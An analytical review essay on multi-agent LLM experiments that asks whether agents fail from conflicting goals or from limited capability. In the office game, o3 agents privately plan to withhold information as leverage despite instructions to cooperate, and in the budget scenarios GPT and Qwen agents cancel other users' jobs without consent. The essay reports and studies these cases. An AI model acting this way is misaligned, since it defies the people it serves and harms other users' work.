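Even a ledger can do more than help an agent remember. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose among three driving routes for 40 rounds. If nine drivers take each of the two outer routes, everyone pays 300. The third route, over a bridge, is the best choice for each driver whatever the others do, but if all 18 take it, everyone pays 360.

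An average of 4.7 drivers took the bridge when the prompt contained the full chat history, with everyone's route choices and the agent's own payoffs. Replacing the history with a summary that omitted the agent's earlier replies raised the average to 10.9. Replacing payoffs with regret, the amount by which the agent fell short of its best option, raised it to 17.4. Leaving out the other drivers' choices brought it to 17.7.

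The summary is a ledger, while regret also does a calculation for the agent and measures success by private gain. Both brought the agents closer to what competent selfish drivers would do, which left the group worse off. Someone who expected a capability aid to increase cooperation would conclude that it had failed. In a version without the bridge, where selfish choices don't lead drivers to a route that is worse for all of them, the summaries raised payoffs. An aid should therefore be judged by whether it brings agents closer to what a competent agent with the same objective would do.

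### Knowing which sum to do

A calculator helps an agent only if the agent knows what to calculate. In *STRIDE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o played both sides of a negotiation over an item worth 1 to the buyer and 0 to the seller. The buyer and seller took turns making offers until a deadline, and a deal lost value with each round of delay.

Suppose there are three rounds, the buyer offers first, and each delay multiplies the deal's value to both sides by 0.8. An agent that knows to use backward induction needs only simple arithmetic to find the opening offer. In the last round, the buyer can offer 0, because the seller has nothing left to wait for. In the second round, the seller therefore has to leave the buyer 0.8 and can ask for 0.2. In the first round, the buyer can offer 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the seller gains nothing by refusing.

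The table shows how often the agents played in line with this reasoning. A code interpreter lets the model write and run its own programs. STRIDE adds purpose-built functions, a working memory and a worked example of the method.

| Rounds allowed | Reasoning alone | Code interpreter | Interpreter and example program | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 35% | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 50% | 27% | 46% | 91% |
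| 9 | 34% | 18% | 27% | 74% |

The code interpreter, the closest of these to a pure calculator, made the results worse. Li and colleagues report that the model tried to program the backward induction and got it wrong. An interpreter did help in the largest of their planning problems without an opponent, where it raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 21 to 50 percent. The bargaining agents seem to have lacked the method more than the arithmetic, though STRIDE supplies so much at once that we can't tell which part produced its gains.

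The agents' failures also left them worse off, which is hard to explain by greed. In three-round games against a seller using STRIDE, unaided buyers paid 0.43 on average when they could have paid 0.22.

A model can also hand the whole calculation to a solver. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), language models translate a description of a game into a formal tree of moves and payoffs. The tree would help diagnose failures even if nobody solved it, because a mistake in it shows that the model misread the rules before choosing a move.

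*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) turns a poker solver's output into readable rules for the model's prompt, then measures how far the model's mix of actions is from the solver's. If the solver bets half the time and checks half the time, a model that bets 60 percent of the time and checks 40 percent is off by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Across eight model configurations, the rules cut the average distance from 0.211 to 0.100. The rules come close to recommending an action, but they can't be a hint to be generous, since one poker player's gain is another's loss.

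### Counting who gains

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested the effect of a list of who benefits, keeping almost everything else the same. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative, the proposer, chose one of four plans to put to a vote. The plan took effect only if all three voted yes; otherwise, each group received a fallback payoff. Before the proposer chose, the representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different one.

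These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

A selfish proposer would prefer the plan that gives it 77 points, but the requester has every reason to veto that plan because the requester's group would lose 9 points. The proposer would then get 41 points instead of the 57 it could have had from the other compromise. A proposer that is both selfish and competent should therefore offer a compromise.

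Ali ran 60 such games with two copies of the proposer in each. Both copies received the same payoffs, request, definition of a gain and reminder that a plan needed three yes votes. Only one copy received the last column, the number of groups that would gain. Without the counts, 6 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that helped everyone. With them, 31 did, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games, such an agreement was reached only with the counts, and in one game only without them.

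The voters never saw the counts. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative whose group would have lost points voted against the other 83. In all 60 games, that representative had requested a plan that would have helped all three groups, though from the ballots alone it looks like an obstacle to agreement.

No voter rejected a mutually beneficial plan, so every missed agreement resulted from the plan the proposer chose. The model always refused a loss when it was the voter, so it had the information it needed to predict the vetoes. Much of the failure therefore came from not using that information when proposing. How much is less certain, because 29 games still failed when the counts were displayed, including the one in the table, where both copies of the proposer offered the 77-point plan.

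The counts contained no new information, because the proposer could already compare each plan with the fallback. They may have reminded it to think about the votes. They may also have hinted at the desired answer, since a proposer that sees a column showing how many groups gain might just pick the highest number. Ali points out that a proposer could succeed by choosing any plan marked 3, without predicting any votes.

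The proposer's choices give some support to the hint interpretation. When it offered a compromise with the counts available, it picked the requested plan 17 times and the compromise that gave its own group more 14 times. A selfish expert would normally prefer the second, although the requested plan may have looked safer because the requester had already asked for it. Even with the counts, the proposer was far from expert. It made a mutually beneficial offer 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from picking one of the four plans at random.

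An earlier run shows why Ali gave both copies the same reminder. In that run, only the copy with the counts got an extra reminder of the three-vote rule, and agreements rose from 1 to 37 out of 60. Some of that increase could have come from the reminder, but the two runs used different games, so comparing them can't show how much.

Ali also gave GPT-4.1 a stronger aid that told proposers how many groups would gain and to assume that voters support a gain and oppose a loss. In 12 games with conflicting interests and a unanimity rule, the aid raised the number of compromise offers from one to nine. Nobody voted on those offers, and because the aid also told proposers how to predict votes, the increase may not be due to the information about gains alone.

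### Workflows that add a goal

Some aids explicitly change the objective. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) guided models through standard game-theoretic steps, such as working out the other player's best reply to each possible move. They measured how often play reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own move. Across ten classic games, this guidance raised the rate from 32 to 69 percent for GPT-4o, from 45 to 76 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 59 to 71 percent for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's o1 improved less, from 78 to 81 percent.

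In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the equilibrium is mutual defection. When GPT-4o and the two Claude models could talk before moving, they reached it in at most one trial out of ten, because they tended to agree to cooperate. With the workflow, they reached it in nine or ten. As with the drivers, the aid revealed a conflict that had not shown when the agents reasoned less carefully.

A second workflow helped two agents divide books, hats and balls when neither knew how much the other valued each item. Agreement rose to 100 percent, from 48 percent for Opus, 64 percent for GPT-4o and 95 percent for Sonnet. The workflow had each agent estimate what the other wanted, which is a capability aid, but it also made agreement the first objective and aimed for divisions in which neither agent would prefer the other's share. The increase therefore can't show that the unaided agents had been unable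 to agree.

A negotiation aid can also produce more breakdowns. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) gave a GPT-4o negotiator a solver that searched for good offers and a method for choosing among them. Its average score in completed deals rose from 20.75 to 24.31, but the share of negotiations that ended in a walk-away rose from 4 to 16 percent. With walk-aways included, the agent's average still rose slightly, from 20.12 to 21.22, while its partner's fell from 16.36 to 12.98. The aid improved the agent's own results, but it would also make the agent's log look more hostile.

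### Separating facts from hints

Any extra text might change how an agent plays, for instance by making it reason longer, so the comparison group should get an irrelevant fact of the same length and format. In Ali's games, this could be a column showing how many of a plan's three payoffs are even. If this dummy column also raised agreements, the content of the original column would not be the explanation. Ali matched the reminder and the definition but did not include a dummy column.

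The format has to match because presentation alone can change how agents vote. In the expulsion experiments, agents approved a law with a delayed removal 74 percent of the time when the ballot showed a one-sentence summary, but 35 percent of the time when it showed the law's full program code.

Another useful test is to give an agent with a selfish objective the same fact in a situation where it would use the fact differently. Ali's proposers were already told to be selfish, but unanimity forces even a selfish proposer to help everyone. Under majority rule, the 77-point plan in the table would pass because two groups gain from it, so a proposer that treats the counts as facts should offer that plan. If it still offers a plan marked 3, it has probably taken the counts as a hint. Ali did not test the counts under majority rule. Without them, 15 of 24 offers passed in GPT-4.1's conflict games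 under that rule, all 15 at one group's expense, so models can exploit a majority when the rules allow it.

In the lake scenario, a researcher could state the safe catch and also announce that this is the last month. A selfish agent would then have no reason to limit itself to the safe catch, so an agent that still takes 10 tons is treating the figure as an instruction. This check matters most for aids like the universalization prompt that Curvo and colleagues retested, which makes the number part of a moral argument.

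In the energy-reserve experiment, one such aid could be to tell the agents that demand was 1.2 times the peak inflow, a ratio that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues never showed them. This would add a fact without mentioning the group's welfare.

The aid also has to be correct. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the output of three tools for 14 models. On average, the models adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68 percent of the time with web search. They often replaced correct answers they had given without tools with these wrong results. A faulty calculator could therefore create an apparent conflict between agents.

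*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents that benefit from accurate tools can do worse with persistently misleading ones than with no feedback. It therefore recommends a matched condition in which the agent gets no task evidence. Without that condition, a researcher could not tell whether a poor result came from the agent's own limits or from the tool.

### When the aid makes no difference

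If agents in a fishing simulation have a calculator and the fish stock still collapses, the cause may be a capability failure rather than a choice to overfish. The agents may never have used the calculator, or they may have entered the wrong sum or overlooked the result.

A log of tool use can distinguish these cases. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) did this for agents that answered questions with a water-chemistry simulator, recording whether the correct value appeared in anything an agent received and, separately, whether the agent gave it as its answer. Some agents got the simulator's whole report, while others got a table of contents and chose which lines to read. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but those with the table of contents answered with it less often. A record of the tool calls alone would not have shown this difference.

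The share of turns in which the agent uses an aid limits how much the aid can help:

overall gain = share of turns in which the agent uses the aid × gain in those turns

Suppose a calculator raises the rate of sustainable catches from 10 to 90 percent whenever an agent uses it, but the agent uses it in only a quarter of its turns. The overall rate rises by 0.25 × 80 = 20 points, to 30 percent. Someone who didn't know how rarely the agent used the calculator could blame greed for the 70 percent of catches that are still unsustainable. Dividing the 20 points by 0.25 recovers the 80-point effect of using the calculator, provided that merely offering it changes nothing. Comparing turns when the agent used the calculator with turns when it didn't would be less reliable, because the agent may use it mostly when it would have been more careful anyway.

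An agent may use an aid without benefiting from it. Sobotka and colleagues added estimates of hidden facts about the game, such as an opponent's habits, to the models' prompts. The estimates changed the models' moves considerably but did not reliably raise their scores. The models were playing for their own points, so unwillingness is a poor explanation for the lack of reliable improvement. In another test, the larger models chose the best move most often when the prompt contained the least information about the opponent's possible strategies, which suggests that extra information can worsen their choices.

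A null result is more informative if the researcher puts the answer in the prompt and asks the agent to state what follows from it before it acts. An agent that writes that taking 20 tons each will empty the lake, and then takes 20, can't have overlooked the forecast. It may still have failed to act on what it knew, as models sometimes do in games with no opponent, but a lack of information no longer explains the catch.

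## Could the agents have succeeded if all of them had tried to?

An agent can't save a lake by itself, even if it acts on a correct forecast, and some lakes can't be saved at all. If the stock starts at 4 tons, below the level from which GovSim's fish recover, the fishery collapses whether the agents are generous or greedy. A failed outcome is therefore weak evidence about the agents' dispositions unless they could have succeeded.

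Researchers can rerun the same task under easier conditions and treat each result as an upper limit on what the original agents could have achieved.

| Ceiling | Who acts | What it removes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | A program that calculates the best moves from full information | All the models' limitations | Is the task possible at all? |
| Single-controller | One model that sees everything and moves for every agent | Communication, split information, opposing goals | Can the model solve it without communicating? |
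| Instructed-cooperation | The same separate agents, all told to serve the group | Opposing goals | Can they do it together? |

Designers can also build a task so that it is guaranteed to have a solution. *CalBench* (2026), a test of meeting scheduling, reserves slots in the agents' calendars for a hidden workable solution before filling the others. To measure the best a single controller could do, *GenCoord* (2026) gave one trained model the local views of two agents, and the model succeeded in all 240 trials.

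Suppose three groups of five fishing agents each land 30 percent of the best possible catch. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One model controlling all five boats | 95 | 95 | 35 |
| Five agents told to serve the group | 90 | 40 | 33 |
| Five agents told to maximise their own income | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Three groups of agents could produce similar logs while failing for different reasons. Group A scores 60 points lower when its agents serve themselves instead of the group, so conflict is a plausible explanation. Group B scores 55 points lower with five agents than with one, even though all five have the same goal, so its main problem is coordination. In group C, the model can't manage the lake even when it controls every boat.

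The single-controller result isn't a true upper limit, because one model with all the information can still make mistakes. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) includes a case in which such a model failed to allocate ten tasks among three agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) subtracts a pair's score from that of a single fully informed agent and warns that the difference can be negative.

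### Mazes that models can solve alone

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. A model working alone got either the complete map or two copies that each hid about half the cells but together showed everything. In the paired version, each agent got one of the incomplete copies. The two could talk for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. Both had the same goal, to reach the exit, so opposing goals can't explain their failures.

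With the complete map, half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse with the two incomplete copies of the map, and almost all did worse when they had to work with another instance of the same model. GPT-5 pairs still reached the exit in 97 percent of runs, but pairs of GPT-4.1-mini, which could solve the mazes alone, reached it in 1 percent.

The choice of partner mattered, and so did who spoke first:

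| Model | Success with its own copy | With a stronger partner, partner opens | Same partner, model opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 52% (o3) | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 53% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 39% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5% | 65% (GPT-5) | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 82% (Grok 3 mini) | 57% |

Some of the failures would look like obstruction in a log. In one run with two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. When the first proposed moving to a cell it saw as open, the second objected that the cell was a wall. The researchers had models annotate conversations, and about half of those contained disagreements, although the agents always shared a goal.

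Davidson and colleagues tested a remedy called relay inference, in which a strong model opens the conversation before a weaker one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map at that point, so it couldn't have solved the maze for them. It typically wrote out its map cell by cell, named a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells. Bringing in o3 later helped less, perhaps because it tended to imitate the vaguer style the weaker agents were already using.

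The comparison with solo play is imperfect because a model working alone submitted a whole route and could review it first, while a pair committed to one move at a time. The model that extracted routes from the conversations also missed some good answers. GPT-5's few failures were parsing errors, and some Claude Sonnet 4 pairs split up to explore separately, which the parser could not handle.

The gap persists in at least one newer model. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, found that GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent of similar mazes with the full map but almost none when two copies exchanged their full responses. They then had agents send only a probability for each possible next move, and trained a small program to correct those probabilities for typical errors. The correction at least doubled success after four rounds compared with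 uncorrected probabilities. For GPT-5.4-nano, however, a crude rule did about as well. It replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right, and the correct move was one of those two 97 percent of the time.

The same study also proves that two agents can do worse than a single controller even when both are perfectly rational. In a small problem with three pieces of information split between them, agents that can only announce the action they think best end up with the wrong one a quarter of the time. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, they reach the answer that a fully informed agent would choose. A gap like group B's could therefore arise because the game didn't let the agents tell each other enough, which is worth checking before blaming them.

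### Failures in puzzles with split information

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) looked more closely at how such conversations go wrong. They ran 100 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents, a 2024 model, on each of four cooperative puzzles.

| Puzzle | How the task was split | Success | Success with added advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract shapes | One agent sees the target sequence, the other places the shapes | 34% | 46% |
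| Map | One sees the obstacles, the other moves | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scene | Each sees a picture with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |

GPT-4o also acted as judge and found 1,621 errors, which the researchers grouped into six types: misreading images, poor spatial reasoning, losing track of progress, ignoring feedback, failing to verify results, and unclear communication. Ignoring feedback best distinguished failure from success, appearing in 78.5 percent of failed conversations and 21.5 percent of successful ones. In one example, an agent learned that two of its four shapes were wrong, tried another sequence, and then resubmitted the first, which would look like stubbornness in a negotiation.

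Finding an error in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. Verification errors were more common in successful conversations (89.3 percent) than in failed ones (70.3 percent). The judge also had instructions to look for cognitive errors and problematic behaviour, so it would probably have described an unwilling agent as confused.

The added advice covered all six types of error, for example by telling agents to change strategy after two failures and never to resubmit a rejected answer. Overall success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 percent (p = 0.019), though the gain was not statistically significant for any single puzzle. The agents already shared a goal, so the advice helped by making them more capable. Hernandez and Wilson did not compare the advice with irrelevant text of the same length. They also did not run a single-controller version, so some of the remaining failures may come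 from GPT-4o's trouble with images rather than from working with a partner.

Another approach is to build checkable requirements into the task, as *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) does. For example, a heavy object might move only if enough agents are in the right place and lift at the same time. The log then shows which requirement the group missed, so no judge has to interpret the conversation.

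### One agent for everyone, or one for each user?

Agents that work for different people may have goals that really compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinating agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

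In the budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had more jobs than the budget could cover. Claude Opus 5 reached 64 percent of the best possible value (the scripted ceiling) as coordinator and 30 percent as a team whose members could message one another. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 32 percent as coordinator and 12 percent as a team. Opus 5 fell 36 points short of the ceiling as coordinator and another 34 points short as a team.

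Some of the 36 points may not reflect a lack of skill. The scoring used exact job values that the agents never saw and had to infer from their users' messages. The researchers also told the coordinator to do its best for everyone, which is different from maximising total value. Teams of four or eight beat the coordinator when they were led by an extra agent told to rank jobs strictly by value.

The 34-point gap does not isolate divided interests either, because the coordinator differs from the team in what it knows as well as whom it serves:

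| | Starts with one user's request | Starts with every user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Serves one user | Team | Not tested |
| Serves everyone | Merge-queue team with a charter | Coordinator |

The most useful test would use agents that each serve one user but have read every request, a combination that has not been tested. If these agents did as well as the coordinator, divided information would have been the main problem.

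Other comparisons in the study show that how information arrives matters a lot, at least for some models. At the clinic, a patient's details arrived either in one call or spread over several. GPT-5.6 Sol's team trailed its coordinator by 36 points when the details were spread out but by only 4 when they arrived together, even though every caller still had a separate agent. For Opus 5, the gap only fell from 14 points to 12. Its agents often booked urgent patients for a later day rather than move someone's routine appointment, which does not seem selfish.

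In the group orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the order often did so before reading a relevant request it had already been sent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without the rule. The agents still worked for different users in the reruns, so unread messages had caused many of the failures.

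Cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent was the most hostile-looking behaviour in the budget scenarios, but it doesn't explain the low scores. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, and runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 agents never did it, and their teams still achieved less than half of what their coordinator did. A more common problem was that nobody took charge. In teams of sixteen, only 10 percent of Sonnet 5 agents ever acted. The jobs started automatically, so when nobody cancelled any, the budget could run out on work that never finished.

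### What can an instruction to cooperate establish?

The charter in the merge-queue scenarios comes closest to testing how well the agents could do when told to cooperate. Four agents each had to fix a piece of code and merge it before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four. The charter told them to treat the four changes as one release and put the most valuable work first. The table shows the value they merged as a percentage of the value of the best feasible plan.

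| Model and condition | Hardest scenario | Second scenario | Third scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coordinator | 79 | 98 | 100 |
| Opus 5, team | 65 | 89 | 91 |
| Opus 5, team with charter | 81 | 86 | 86 |
| Opus 5, charter that defines value | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Sonnet 5, coordinator | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| Sonnet 5, team | 55 | 89 | 89 |
| Sonnet 5, team with charter | 58 | 92 | 89 |
| Sonnet 5, charter that defines value | 59 | 95 | 100 |

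In the hardest scenario, the charter brought Opus 5's team level with its coordinator. The agents may have been putting their own users first before, but the improvement could also have come from the charter's instructions on how to rank the work and to settle the order within 15 minutes. The original agents weren't purely selfish, since the ordinary team's notes already told each agent to help land the most valuable set of changes.

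Agents can misunderstand an instruction to cooperate. Opus 5's score in the hardest scenario rose from 81 to 100 when the charter explained that "value" meant the consequences users had described, divided by the testing time still needed. Someone who had tried only the charter without this explanation would have underestimated the score that cooperating agents could reach.

Telling agents to cooperate may also make them work harder. An agent told that everyone depends on it may reason for longer or check its answers more often, and that alone could raise the group's score. A fair comparison would use an equally emphatic selfish prompt and record how much each agent reasons, how many messages it sends and how often it acts. If effort rises only under the cooperative prompt, a higher score does not show that the original agents had opposing goals.

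These problems make the result of an instructed-cooperation run a lower bound on what the agents can do together. For Opus 5, the first charter even lowered the score in two of the three scenarios. Agents may also fail to do what the instruction asks, like the agents that withheld information in Yadav and colleagues' study. Trying several wordings of the instruction and taking the best result therefore helps. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the researcher should confirm it on fresh runs.

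If agents reach the ceiling when told to cooperate but fail under their original goals, they could have succeeded, and conflict becomes a more credible explanation for the failure. If they miss the ceiling even when told to cooperate, the original failure can't safely be attributed to conflict, because agents can fail the same way without opposing goals, as Khatua and colleagues' pairs of coding agents did. Conflict is still possible in that case. Group B's agents land only 40 percent of the possible catch when they are all told to serve the group, and one of them may still be overfishing on purpose when they return to their own goals.

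## When agents told to cooperate still fail, are they unwilling or unable?

When agents share a goal and still fail, they usually lack the necessary skill. Yadav and colleagues argue that several capable models in their game were an exception because they withheld information on purpose. In their lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they write that many of the models refused to help.

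### An office where helping is free

Ten copies of one model play office workers for 20 rounds. The office has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with its own set of about ten. Every agent always has two open tasks. Each task needs four randomly drawn pieces and pays $10,000. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit. Agents keep copies of what they send. They can also send a false value, which halves the revenue of any task that uses it.

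The harness credits a task's revenue to the agent that submits it, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own total. The payoffs therefore give an agent no reason to help or to refuse. Its only reason to help is the prompt, which includes instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

The ceiling is the average score of a script that requests every missing piece from every holder, answers every request, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes one round for requesting and one for submitting, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in ten two-round cycles. The script averaged 204 because copies spread through the office and some later tasks need less waiting. Over five runs each, the eight models averaged between 11.8 tasks (GPT-4.1-mini, 5.8 percent of the ceiling) and 161 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.9 percent).

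The paper reports that capability does not predict cooperation. OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9 percent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50.4 percent. Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between models' answers (r = 0.16). But with so few models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

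### Automating one side of the exchange

To find out why the groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the harness requested every agent's missing pieces from the listed holders each round, and the agents decided whether to send them. In the other, the harness answered every request truthfully, and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit. Yadav and colleagues treat a low score in the first condition as a failure of cooperation and in the second as a failure of competence.

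The table shows output as a share of the ceiling. The last column multiplies the two scores before it.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.4% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 15.8% |

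Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability, because its agents sent what others asked for but were bad at asking. In *The Collaboration Tax*, pairs that failed at constraint puzzles also often never asked for facts that only their partner had. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and its partner the manual. A small Gemma model left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges. It had nothing to gain by leaving the code out, so an agent can fail to send a vital fact without wanting to withhold it.

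GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions. In separate runs, it finished 10.0 tasks in 10 rounds and 11.2 in 30, so it may have finished very few tasks after the first 10 rounds of the longer runs.

o3 and o3-mini look nearly identical in the two automated columns, and the paper gives them the same diagnosis. Both could ask and submit almost perfectly, so both must have been withholding.

That inference depends on the two halves of the job being separable. The score measures what a group achieves when one half is automated. We can treat it as a measure of the other half only if we assume that doing both at once is no harder than doing each alone, and that the automation changes nothing else for the agents.

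The product column is a rough check on this assumption. If failures to share lose a fixed fraction of the possible tasks, and failures to ask and submit lose another, multiplying the two scores should predict the score with nothing automated. The prediction is within 10 points of the actual score for six of the eight models, including o3, but it is 21 points too low for GPT-5-mini and 35 points too low for o3-mini.

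### Why did o3-mini get worse?

When requests were automated, o3-mini's output fell by two thirds, from about 103 tasks to 35, even though replacing the agents' imperfect requests with perfect ones should only have helped. If o3-mini had simply been unwilling to share, it should have completed no more tasks than that when it wrote its own requests.

Its agents did answer fewer requests, 76.5 percent instead of 94.6 percent, but this drop is too small to explain the loss. Suppose each request for a piece has a 76.5 percent chance of success and the harness repeats failed requests every round. Collecting four pieces then takes 1.9 tries on average instead of one, so a task takes about 2.9 rounds instead of two, and the group should still reach 68 percent of the ceiling. The same calculation gives 89 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, which reached 90.7 percent, while o3-mini reached 17.2 percent.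 For refusals to do that much damage, agents would have to withhold the same few pieces round after round.

The agents also became worse at submitting tasks they could already complete. Pipeline efficiency, the paper's measure of this, fell from 95.4 to 60.7 percent. Unwillingness to help is a poor explanation, since submitting a finished task earns $10,000 for the agent and for the group. The drop also shows that the condition doesn't isolate sharing, because the agents still controlled submission. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in this condition to withholding, delay or false values, which leaves out late submission.

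Overload could explain both declines. At the start, an agent holds about a tenth of all pieces, so it lacks 3.6 pieces per task on average, or 7.2 for its two tasks. If the harness requests all of these every round, each agent receives about seven requests a round while managing its own two tasks. Multiplying messages per task by the number of tasks gives roughly 450 messages per run for o3-mini without automation and 820 with automated requests.

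A group that falls behind also gets its unanswered requests again next round, on top of new ones, while a group that answers promptly clears its queue. A small initial weakness could therefore grow into a collapse, which would help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash coped with the same automation although it is hardly a stronger model.

Some independent evidence suggests that models struggle with many small items at once. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models batches of simple items, such as film reviews to classify and count, that the models handled well one at a time. Accuracy fell slightly at around 20 to 100 items and collapsed at much larger numbers, and the number of items affected it more than the length of the text. After twenty rounds of seven requests, an agent's prompt would contain about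 140 requests, if it keeps them all. From these results alone, we would expect o3-mini's output to fall moderately, not by two thirds. But answering a request takes more steps than classifying a review, because the agent has to find the piece, copy its value and address it correctly.

Another of the paper's experiments, which doubled the number of agents to 20, is not evidence of overload. Yadav and colleagues report that o3-mini's pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4 to 46.8 percent, which they interpret as agents struggling to process requests and submit on time. But the two percentages measure different quantities, and the 20-agent figure is the 187 completed tasks divided by an ideal total of 400. As a share of the ideal total, o3-mini's output barely changed, from 50.4 to 46.7 percent. The larger group also doesn't double each agent's burden, since there are twice as many agents to answer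 twice as many requests.

GPT-5-mini's results are also hard to reconcile with withholding. When the harness made the requests, the GPT-5-mini agents answered 65 percent of them instead of 45 percent, but output fell by half. Agents can share more without finishing more work. *Silo-Bench* (2026) found in 1,620 experiments on distributed problems that agents actively exchanged information but consistently failed to combine it.

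Unwillingness could still explain o3-mini's behaviour. An agent writing its own request can explain why it needs a piece or offer something in return, while an automatic request may do neither. A model that returns favours might answer the first kind and neglect the second. That would be real unwillingness, but only in response to automatic requests, and it wouldn't explain why the agents were slower to submit their own tasks.

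### What the private thoughts reveal

Each agent also wrote private thoughts every round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding, leverage or bargaining power, or putting the agent's own tasks first, and counted thoughts with such phrases as "hard defection". They left out phrases such as "wait for", which may be innocent. By this count, 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts counted as hard defection, compared with 8.1 percent for GPT-5-mini, 0.1 percent for o3-mini and none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

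The figure for o3-mini is another reason to doubt that it withheld on purpose. In the runs behind that figure, its agents wrote almost nothing about holding back, yet they averaged only 27.2 tasks, far below the 102.8 in the main experiment. It is unclear why these runs went so much worse.

o3's thoughts are the best evidence of deliberate withholding. One agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need". Another called a piece with the value 100 a great bargaining chip. The instructions don't mention a market, yet o3 used trading terms 27 times per 1,000 words, about 30 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

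Word searches are crude, because a search for "leverage" counts both an agent that wants leverage over a colleague and one that plans to leverage the directory. The paper also describes the thoughts as coming before the actions, but the required answer format puts the list of actions first. An agent may therefore have written its thoughts to justify actions it had already listed, although later prompts included earlier thoughts and could carry a bargaining plan forward.

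Labels from a more elaborate scheme can also be a poor guide to how much agents share. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained three small models to work together. After training, all three shared more private information on one of the tests, but the rate of failures labelled "information withholding", pooled over three tests, barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.7 percent.

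Both of o3's remarks also seem to rest on mistakes about the rules. An agent doesn't need to hold back a piece to keep it, because senders retain a copy. A piece with the value 100 is worth no more than any other, because the number is only used to check that the information is accurate. The printed instructions tell agents to use the send command "to transfer" information and never mention that the sender keeps a copy. If sending meant giving a piece up, waiting and trading would be reasonable even for an agent that cared only about the group.

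An attentive agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its own list, and other models behaved well with the same prompt. Still, if o3 bargained because it misread this rule, its withholding was both deliberate and a capability failure, since it would stop once o3 understood the game.

Bargaining could also serve a selfish agent. Sending a piece does not itself affect the sender's revenue, but if colleagues send pieces only in exchange for others, an agent can hold a piece back and trade it for something useful later. An agent that had started pursuing its own revenue instead of the group's, without saying so, might trade for that reason. The prompt may have encouraged this by showing a board with every agent's revenue.

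### Three attempted remedies

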